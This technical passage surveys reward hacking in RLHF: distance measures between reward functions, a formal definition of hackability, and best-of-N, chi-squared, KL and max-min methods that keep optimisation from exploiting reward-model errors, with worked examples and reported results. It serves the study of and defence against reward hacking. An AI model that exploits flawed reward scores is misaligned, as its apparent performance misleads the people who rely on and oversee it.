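A distance can still be a good predictor when its bound is vacuous. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested this on 192 randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions each. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions and moved from one function towards the other in 16 steps, because otherwise nearly all the pairs would have been far apart. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each one, they found the optimal policy under each reward function and measured how much it lost under the other, as a share of the range.

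| Distance | Differences removed | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | none | 0.304 |
| $L_2$ after normalising | scale | 0.618 |
| EPIC | scale, shaping | 0.778 |
| DARD | scale, shaping | 0.782 |
| STARC (VAL, $L_2$) | scale, shaping, redistribution | 0.856 |
| STARC (VAL, $L_1$) | scale, shaping, redistribution | 0.873 |

DARD, from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is a variant of EPIC that accounts for the environment's behaviour. The $L_1$ version of STARC sums absolute differences instead of squared differences.

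The ordering supports the theory, since removing more of the irrelevant differences gives a better predictor. But the experiment is an average-case test of a worst-case measure. It compares only optimal policies, while soundness covers every pair of policies, and its rewards are random, so they lack the structure of a reward model's errors. The guarantee also did not determine which distance predicted best. All 36 STARC metrics in the experiment have it, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. A version of EPIC with different norms reached 0.830, and the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that is not a STARC metric. The guarantee seems to protect against very poor predictors, since some versions of EPIC had correlations as low as 0.052.

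Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in a simulated maze where a perfect reward function led to an average return of −5.2. Two reward models with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced policies that scored −5.5 and −5.6, while two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to scores of −27 and −31. The distance also separated good reward models from bad ones in a second maze with the wall moved.

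"Mirage", a reward function built to defeat this distance, matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. With random movement as the coverage distribution, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.02, lower than that of either good model, yet training on it gave a return of −30. Only a mixture of random and expert movement exposed the problem, raising the distance to 0.40. A distance averaged over a sample can therefore miss a rare error, just as a test score can.

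### What an unhackable reward would require

Instead of asking how much a proxy reward could cost, one can ask whether it could ever point the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may overlook a difference but may never reverse one.

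In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these behaviors in opposite orders.

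Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove a general result about rich sets of policies. A set is rich if it contains some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable on such a set, then either the two are equivalent (they rank all the policies identically) or at least one is trivial (it gives every policy the same value). This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums are neither equivalent nor trivial, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, so the pair is hackable. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this result, because those sets are rich too.

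The theorem does not cover the set of policies that a neural network can represent, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies. But a similar argument applies to the network's parameters. Unless the two rewards always improve in the same direction, some small change to the parameters improves one reward and worsens the other.

The result for finite sets of policies is more favourable, although the original theorem needed a correction. It stated that, for any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent, provided at least two policies differ in how often they take each action. This fails for a set of exactly two policies, because a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or tie them (trivial). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies the missing condition, that the policies'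 action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The same paper proves the result for rich sets again by a more general route, so the main conclusion stands. The finite theorem has little practical use, however, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and training adjusts probabilities continuously.

Unhackability is much stricter than low regret. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.51 and 1. The pair is hackable because the model scores a policy that always gives the middle reply above one that gives the best reply 50.5% of the time and the worst reply otherwise, while the true reward ranks the two policies the other way round. Yet fully optimising the model's score still produces the best reply, and no change of policy that raises that score can lower the true reward by more than 0.01. The STARC distance between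 the two reward functions is about 0.006.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training policies on them in a controlled setting and validating those policies before deployment.

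*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. Hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, optimising the model that scores the middle reply 0.51 does not lead to hacking. Optimising the model with the single harmful reply does, despite a correlation of 0.99, because the optimised policy gets a true reward of 0 and the reference policy gets about 0.45.

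### Where anyone can compute the distance

All of these comparisons require the true reward. Researchers have it in simulations, where they write it themselves, and have an imperfect substitute in gold-reward experiments. For a deployed language model they have neither, so they can't measure how far the learned reward is from the true one.

Gleave and colleagues accept that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest two ways around this. Developers could compare reward models trained by different methods and put more trust in large clusters that agree. However, models trained on the same annotators' choices may agree because they have learned the same mistakes. Developers could also use costly queries to build one reward function within a known distance of the truth, then compare cheaper models with it. But establishing that distance requires the same missing information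 about the true reward.

Needing to know how the environment behaves is a smaller obstacle. When a language model writes a single reply, each action adds a token to the text. The environment of an agent that browses websites or deals with people is harder to model, but VAL needs only samples from it. Estimation is a more serious problem. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two equivalent reward functions whose real distance is 0. The estimates still put the test reward functions in the expected order, but a bound based on them would be useless. EPIC has a further weakness. As *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* argues, it evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

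Robotics researchers also lack a true reward, so they use simulated users whose preferences they set. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) examined a common measure in this work, the angle between the learned and true weights on features such as speed and smoothness. They proved that near-perfect agreement on the weights can still allow unlimited regret. This is consistent with the soundness of STARC metrics, which holds within one fixed environment and applies to regret measured as a share of the range. In three simulated robot tasks, agreement on the weights had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the reward earned. Measuring the reward directly did not solve the problem, because in two of the tasks the results in one setting had correlations of only 0.44 and 0.48 with those in another.

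These distances are easier to use in proofs, where the true reward can be any function and nobody has to know it. Skalse and Abate used a STARC metric to study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions by assuming a model of how people choose. They found that even a slightly wrong model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

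## Penalties that keep a policy near familiar outputs

Developers who cannot measure a reward model's distance from the true reward can still limit how far optimisation moves a policy from the reference policy. They can cap the number of draws in best-of-N, or they can add a penalty for moving away. Only some forms of penalty grow as fast as the undetected error a reward model might have on rare replies.

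### Best-of-N with too few draws and too many

The only control in best-of-N is the number of draws. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $N$ above a minimum size, Huang and colleagues prove that regret against a comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term accounts for the loss from drawing too few replies. A comparison policy with coefficient $C$ gives at most $C/M$ of its probability to replies that it produces more than $M$ times as often as the reference policy does. A sample larger than $M$ by a logarithmic factor is enough to imitate the rest of the policy closely. Doubling the sample therefore roughly halves the part of the policy that can't be imitated closely.

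The second term is the loss from trusting the scores. The coefficient of best-of-N is at most $N$, so the basic bound on the reward model's error becomes $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

Suppose the comparison policy's coefficient $C$ is 10 and the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Without the constant and the logarithm, the two terms add up to 0.54 for 20 draws, 0.19 for 159 draws (the minimum), 0.33 for 1,000 draws and 1.00 for 10,000 draws, where the bound is vacuous. Up to logarithms, the best number of draws $N$ grows as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the bound at the best $N$ grows as $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. That bound is worse than the limit of about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ that applies to every algorithm. Cutting the error tenfold lowers the limit tenfold but lowers the best-of-N bound only 4.6-fold.

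A sharper analysis would not close the gap. Suppose a share $1/N$ of the reference policy's replies get the highest scores, and the reward model overvalues each of them by $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. The mean squared error is then $\varepsilon^2$ for any $N$, and best-of-N returns one of these replies about 63% of the time. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the overvalued replies can be worth 0 and score 1, while all the others are worth almost 1 and are scored correctly. The average true value of best-of-N's replies is then about 0.63 lower than that of the reference policy's.

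Huang and colleagues prove that regret can grow as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the comparison policy's coefficient is small. They also prove that for every $N$ there is a problem on which regret is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. They point out that in practice it may be impossible to know where performance starts to fall, especially for each prompt separately.

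When the uniform coefficient $C_\infty$ (the largest probability ratio) is small, the first term shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, and tuning $N$ reduces regret to about $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$. In the earlier right-or-wrong example, where both coefficients are 50, if the error is 0.01, about 230 draws bring regret within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

### Why a chi-squared penalty is pessimistic

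The chi-squared divergence between a policy and the reference policy is a simple function of the coverage coefficient:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(C^{\pi} - 1)$$

According to the basic bound, the true reward of a policy is at least its average score minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. For any positive $\beta$, that product is at most $\beta C^\pi/2 + \varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, because the product of two numbers never exceeds the average of their squares. Therefore

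$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] \;-\; \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so maximising the score minus a chi-squared penalty also maximises a proven lower bound on the true reward, as a pessimistic method should. Moving towards rare replies raises this bound only if the gain in score exceeds the possible error in the scores of those replies.

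The maximising policy's estimate is at least as high as the comparison policy's. Its regret is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{\beta\, C^{\pi^*}}{2} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

and the learned policy's own coefficient no longer appears. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes the total $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, which is within a factor of eight of the limit for all algorithms.

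A KL penalty uses the logarithm of the probability ratio instead. If a policy always returns a reply that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, the KL penalty is $13.8\beta$ and the chi-squared penalty is about $500{,}000\beta$. The reward model's error on that reply could be as large as $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$. As replies get rarer, the possible error grows as the square root of the probability ratio, so it eventually exceeds the KL penalty whatever the value of $\beta$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can therefore fail to achieve the optimal guarantee for every choice of $\beta$.

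The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so a high score can outweigh a low reference probability. Suppose about 90% of replies are ordinary and worth 0, 10% are good and worth 0.1, and one in 10,000 is worth 0 but gets a score of 1 from the reward model. The model scores all the others correctly, so its error is 0.01.

| Method | Good replies returned | Falsely scored replies returned |
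|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.145$ (the best value) | 17% | 8% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\beta = 0.0032$ | 97% | 3% |
| Best of 50 | 99% | 0.5% |
| Best of 10,000 | 37% | 63% |

If exponential weights are strong enough to separate a score of 0.1 from a score of 0, they also let the false score of 1 dominate. With the chi-squared penalty, weights grow only in proportion to scores. Best-of-N does very well at 50 draws because the uniform coefficient here is only 10, but its results depend on stopping before N gets too large.

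### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty without any training. The best policy under the penalty gives each reply the probability

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot \max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm approximates this policy in four steps:

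1. Draw $N$ replies from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ averages 1 over the sample. This takes little more than sorting the scores.
3. Use that formula to give each reply a weight $w$. Replies that score below $\lambda$ get a weight of zero, and above $\lambda$ the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Go through the replies in turn and accept each with probability $w/M$, where $M = (1-\lambda)/\beta$ is the weight of a reply with the maximum score. Return the first reply accepted.

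If four replies have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5, the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and $M$ is 5. The algorithm accepts the third reply with a probability of 20% and the fourth with 60%. If $\beta$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ falls to 0, the weights become 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and any of the replies could be accepted.

With four draws and $\beta$ at 0.1, the algorithm rejects every draw 32% of the time. The formal version then returns one more draw from the reference policy, while the version used in the experiments falls back on best-of-N. To make such failures rare, $N$ needs to be about $1/\beta$ times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take about $e^{1/\beta}$ draws. At $\beta = 0.05$, the algorithm needs about 20 draws, while sampling from the KL-penalised policy can take about 485 million, before the logarithmic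 factor.

The best $\beta$ requires about $\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$ draws, or roughly 300 if the coefficient $C$ is 10 and the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can reach the optimal regret with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ draws. Once $N$ is large enough for a given $\beta$, the same bound holds for every larger $N$. If performance starts out better than the bound, it can still decline with more draws, but it cannot fall below the bound.

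### Results on questions with checkable answers

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K (short arithmetic word problems), college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. They generated about 20,000 replies per question from language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison both methods had a budget of 8,192 draws. These are the results on GSM8K for Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, as percentage changes relative to the reference policy's accuracy:

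| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.87 ± 0.94 | −5.61 ± 1.13 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.61 ± 0.92 | +4.10 ± 1.08 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.03 ± 0.90 | +12.12 ± 0.95 |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +12.44 ± 0.88 | +13.12 ± 0.96 |

With the weakest reward model, the penalty prevented a loss but produced almost no gain. With the two strongest, it made little difference.

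The pattern is similar across all 44 reported combinations of task, language model and reward model. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N in 15, and they tied in one. With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism led in ten of eleven cases and tied in the other, but with ARMO-RM it led in only four of eleven. Many of the differences are not statistically significant. InferenceTimePessimism trailed most clearly on GSM8K with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM, where it raised accuracy by 53%, compared with 64% for best-of-N.

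Best-of-N does well on these tasks partly because every answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that a tuned best-of-N is near-optimal in this case, and they expect a larger gap between the two methods where quality varies more finely, such as in the correctness of whole proofs. Their small trial on open-ended questions was too noisy to show which method was better.

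The comparison also uses the best penalty strength found for InferenceTimePessimism but keeps $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N, even where fewer draws would have done better. Sriraman and Block note that in these experiments best-of-N with a tuned $N$ mostly beat the chi-squared method, either in accuracy or in the number of draws needed. Block was also an author of the original paper. The experiments support the claim that the penalty makes a large number of draws safer, but they give little reason to think that it finds better answers than best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$.

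### Choosing the penalty when the constants are unknown

The best $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, but a developer typically knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C^{\pi^*}$. Both also vary from prompt to prompt, so the reward model can be much less accurate on a few prompts than its average error suggests.

The guarantee still holds if the guess for $\beta$ is wrong, but it is weaker. If $\beta$ is ten times too large or too small, the regret bound for the exact chi-squared policy roughly triples. In the example with the false scores, a $\beta$ ten times too large cuts the share of good replies from 97% to 38%, and nearly all the rest are ordinary replies. A $\beta$ ten times too small cuts it to 72% and raises the share of falsely scored replies from 3% to 28%.

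A developer can instead choose $\beta$ by trying several values and checking the results against true answers. The evidence for the chosen value is then average-case, and how far it can be trusted depends on whether the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. The regret bound still holds, but nobody can work out its size. The developer could also use the same true answers to choose a good $N$ for best-of-N, which removes much of the penalty's practical advantage.

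The guarantee is easier to use as a limit on harm than as a promise of near-optimal performance, because the reference policy's coefficient is 1 and the error is the only unknown in a comparison with it. With $\beta = \varepsilon$, the exact chi-squared policy earns on average at most $2\varepsilon$ less true reward than the reference policy. If a developer could establish that the error is at most 0.01, the average loss would be at most 0.02. A loss of 0.02 could still mean a catastrophic reply 2% of the time if each such reply lowers the true reward by only one unit, so the reward scale has to reflect how bad the worst outcomes are.

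### The same penalty during training

InferenceTimePessimism requires many samples for every prompt. Chi-squared preference optimisation, developed by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, builds the penalty into training so that the finished model can answer with a single sample.

Chi-squared preference optimisation modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, a score can be calculated from the policy that is optimal for it. Up to a constant for each prompt, the score of a reply $y$ is $\beta \log z$, where $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the annotators' choices. Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, which changes one line of the code.

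Under DPO, making a reply 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy requires evidence that its reward is higher by $6.9\beta$, compared with about $1{,}006\beta$ under the new formula. The logarithm in the new formula comes from a KL penalty that remains alongside the chi-squared one. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some replies a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy.

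Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons their method needs depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, whereas guarantees for DPO generally depend on coverage of every policy that training could produce. Their paper also identifies a limitation of the earlier pessimistic method of Liu and colleagues, which adds an imitation loss to DPO. That method's guarantee assumes, roughly, that if the language model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Large language models do not meet this condition, and without it the guarantee can fail.

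Their own guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of a single true reward. If the annotators' choices follow no such reward, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. They also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee for this goal that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a later method that doesn't require knowing which policy produced the data, but its proof covers only problems with finitely many prompts and replies.

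### Ruling out unfamiliar tokens

Penalties on the whole distribution also discourage harmless changes. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. They instead divide tokens into supported and unsupported ones. A token is supported if it has a positive probability under the behaviour policy $b$, the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data.

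Reinforcement learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of adding token $a$ to text $s$, meaning the total reward expected afterwards. Dai and colleagues change the update for this value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{the usual update} & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value possible. They prove that repeated updates settle on a single answer, and that training on these values leads to a policy that uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the values of supported tokens are the same as without the change, so the method imposes no charge inside the familiar region.

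To test whether unsupported tokens identify the replies that a reward model misjudges, the researchers collected replies from throughout an RLHF run and paired them with replies from the initial model. The reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs when the replies were fully supported, about the same as on its test set, and on 58.1% when they were not. Random guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported replies also rose during training. In the gold-reward experiments, the method outperformed other ways of limiting overoptimization.

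However, the proofs show only that the policy converges to the one with the highest learned reward among supported policies, and a reward model that gets a quarter of supported pairs wrong leaves many errors to exploit. A reply can also be very rare even when each of its tokens is common. In the earlier example of a 200-token reply, every token is supported, but the coverage coefficient reaches 190 million. Support is also hard to define in practice, because a language model gives every token some probability and someone has to choose a cutoff.

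### Tests and alternatives from 2026

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) independently tested InferenceTimePessimism on the same three sets of questions, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, no larger than the original ones, and up to 1,024 draws. As before, Best-of-N typically improved and then declined. InferenceTimePessimism did not decline, but it stopped improving early. The results were the same on a set of open-ended instructions judged by a gold reward model.

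Hsu and colleagues argue that the right penalty depends on how scores are distributed near the top. They argue that a weight that rises exponentially with the score is better at picking out the few best replies when high scores are rare, but a linear weight is safer when many replies score close to the maximum. Their method estimates the shape of the top scores for each prompt and chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared. It reached a higher peak true reward than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline seen in best-of-N. But the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws, and because it uses only the reward model's scores, it cannot detect whether the top ones are wrong.

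A penalty can also target individual replies. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the chi-squared method overly conservative because it treats equally unusual replies alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, and take a large prediction error as a sign of an unfamiliar one. The adjusted score is $\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$, where $\alpha$ is the squared prediction error and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. They trained this network only on GSM8K replies, then applied it to three benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter language model. With 512 draws, accuracy was:

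| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, Yu and colleagues got better results by ignoring the reward model than by using it. Much of the method's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical replies, which are more likely to be in the required answer format. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 replies was long, wrong and in the wrong format. A more accurate prediction network did not help, apparently because it also learned to predict the features of unusual replies. The method has a guarantee only in a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong assumptions, so Yu and colleagues give up a general worst-case bound for better performance on these tasks.

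Sriraman and Block simplify the algorithm while keeping a guarantee. Their version returns a random reply from the top-scoring $1/M$ of the sample, for example one of the top 100 out of 10,000. No reply then becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was before selection, however many draws there are. In the example with the false scores, choosing from the top 10% gives a good reply 99.9% of the time. The number of draws no longer needs tuning, but $M$ does, since choosing from the top 0.01% would return only falsely scored replies.

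They judge policies by win rate against the reference policy. By that measure, tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method's regret can be arbitrarily many times larger than their method's, even with the best $\beta$. The chi-squared penalty is therefore optimal only for the measures of error and regret that Huang and colleagues chose.

Pessimism can also give good and bad replies the same score. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm scores each reply by the lowest reward that any function compatible with the training data would give it. Neither of the two candidate replies is good under every compatible function, so both score zero and the algorithm has no basis for picking the good one.

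## Choosing which reward errors to guard against

Every pessimistic method treats some reward functions as possibly true and rules out the rest. Max-min training makes that choice explicit. A developer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$ and looks for the policy that earns the most under the least favourable reward function in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; J_r(\pi)$$

If the true reward is in the set, the policy earns at least this max-min value. The adversary here picks the function under which the policy earns the least, whereas Regan and Boutilier's adversary picks the one under which the policy has the most regret.

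The protection that max-min training gives depends almost entirely on the set of reward functions the adversary can choose from. If the set contains only the reward model, max-min training is ordinary optimisation and gives no protection. If it contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the adversary can give every reply a 0, and no policy looks better than any other. A useful set lies between these extremes. The developer needs a reason to believe that the set contains the true reward, and needs to know what the set implies about replies that the reference policy never produces.

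The worst case also depends on whether the adversary must choose one reward function for all replies or can set each reply's reward separately. Suppose reply A is worth 0.4, while either B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, or the reverse. An adversary who must choose one of these two functions cannot reduce the expected reward of an equal mix of B and C below 0.5. An adversary who sets each reward separately can make both B and C worth 0, so A becomes the cautious choice. Setting rewards separately makes the worst case easier to compute but more pessimistic.

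### Rewards that fit the comparisons

Many reward functions explain a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and the true reward could be any of them. Some theoretical methods draw a boundary around the functions that fit well enough and use the least favourable one inside it, but nobody can do that computation for a language model. Liu and colleagues, whose 2024 method adds an imitation loss to DPO, arrived at that loss by replacing the boundary with a price. Their adversary may choose any function in a broad class but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

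$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets how much worse a fit the adversary will accept to lower the policy's reward. The formula subtracts the reward of a baseline policy because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without that term, the adversary could lower every score by the same amount without changing the loss.

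The adversary can do little to lower the score of a reply that often won its comparisons, because doing so raises the loss. But it can lower the score of a reply unlike any in the data with almost no increase in loss, unless the function class links that reply's score to the scores of familiar replies.

A little algebra removes the adversary. Liu and colleagues first swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires a convexity condition of the kind that large language models do not meet. For a fixed reward function, the best policy under a KL penalty then has the exponential form described earlier, so they can write the reward in terms of that policy. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

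$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\;+\;\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline policy's replies. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the replies that annotators chose.

A small example shows the effect of adding an imitation loss to DPO. Three replies have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a comparison in which the first beat the second. DPO drives the probability of the second reply to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between the first and the third, so the trained model may give the third a probability of one half. Adding the imitation loss moves all the probability to the first reply.

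The measured gains are small. GPT-4 rated the new method's replies above DPO's 56% of the time with one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% with another. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so either gain could be due to chance. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on a 1-billion-parameter model in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, and DPO did better on film reviews and on summaries, where its win rate against human-written ones was 38.8%, compared with 34.0% for the new method.

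The theoretical guarantee is also loose. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the regret bound contains the factor $(1+e^{R})^2$, which is about 14 for $R=1$ and 22,000 for $R=5$. This factor reflects the real difficulty of estimating large reward gaps from comparisons. When one reply is far better than another, annotators nearly always pick it, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. For $R=5$, even with a coverage coefficient of 1 and the simplest possible class of reward functions, the bound at 95% confidence is vacuous until the developer has about 90 million comparisons.

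Xu and colleagues put the pessimism into the reward model instead. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning, starts from a trained reward model and repeats two steps. First, best-of-64 sampling picks the reply that the current model scores highest. Then an update lowers that reply's score relative to a reply from a reference policy, while keeping the loss on the comparisons low. Since best-of-64 sampling finds the replies that the current model overrates most, the method doesn't require training a second policy as an adversary.

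They then trained policies on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared the resulting summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not. But the pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 points above the standard recipe of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't explain the result, because it covers best-of-N policies. Best-of-64 moves at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, while the policy that won 40.8% of its comparisons was 114 nats from the reference policy.

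Both guarantees assume that the true reward belongs to the class of functions that the reward model can represent. Held-out comparisons can show that a particular function fits badly, but no test can confirm that the class contains the true reward. Systematic annotator bias is an ordinary way for the assumption to fail. If annotators tend to prefer confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers, every function that fits their choices well has the same fault, and more data from them makes the adversary less able to correct it. Sets of this kind protect against having too few comparisons, but not against having biased ones.

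### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the observation that designers usually choose a proxy reward that tracks their goal under some typical behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

They make this precise with the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters. A proxy's correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two over the reference policy's occupancy measure. Their definition of reward hacking, given earlier, uses this correlation. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

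Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi)\;-\;\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Comparing occupancy measures catches changes that a comparison of single actions would miss. A car that steers a fraction further to the left at each moment takes nearly the same actions as before but ends up in a different lane. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that this penalty led to more true reward than the usual penalty on actions.

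Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turned the definition into an uncertainty set. The set contains every reward function with correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy and a fixed mean and variance. Correlation is a property of the whole function, so an adversary choosing from this set cannot lower every reward at once.

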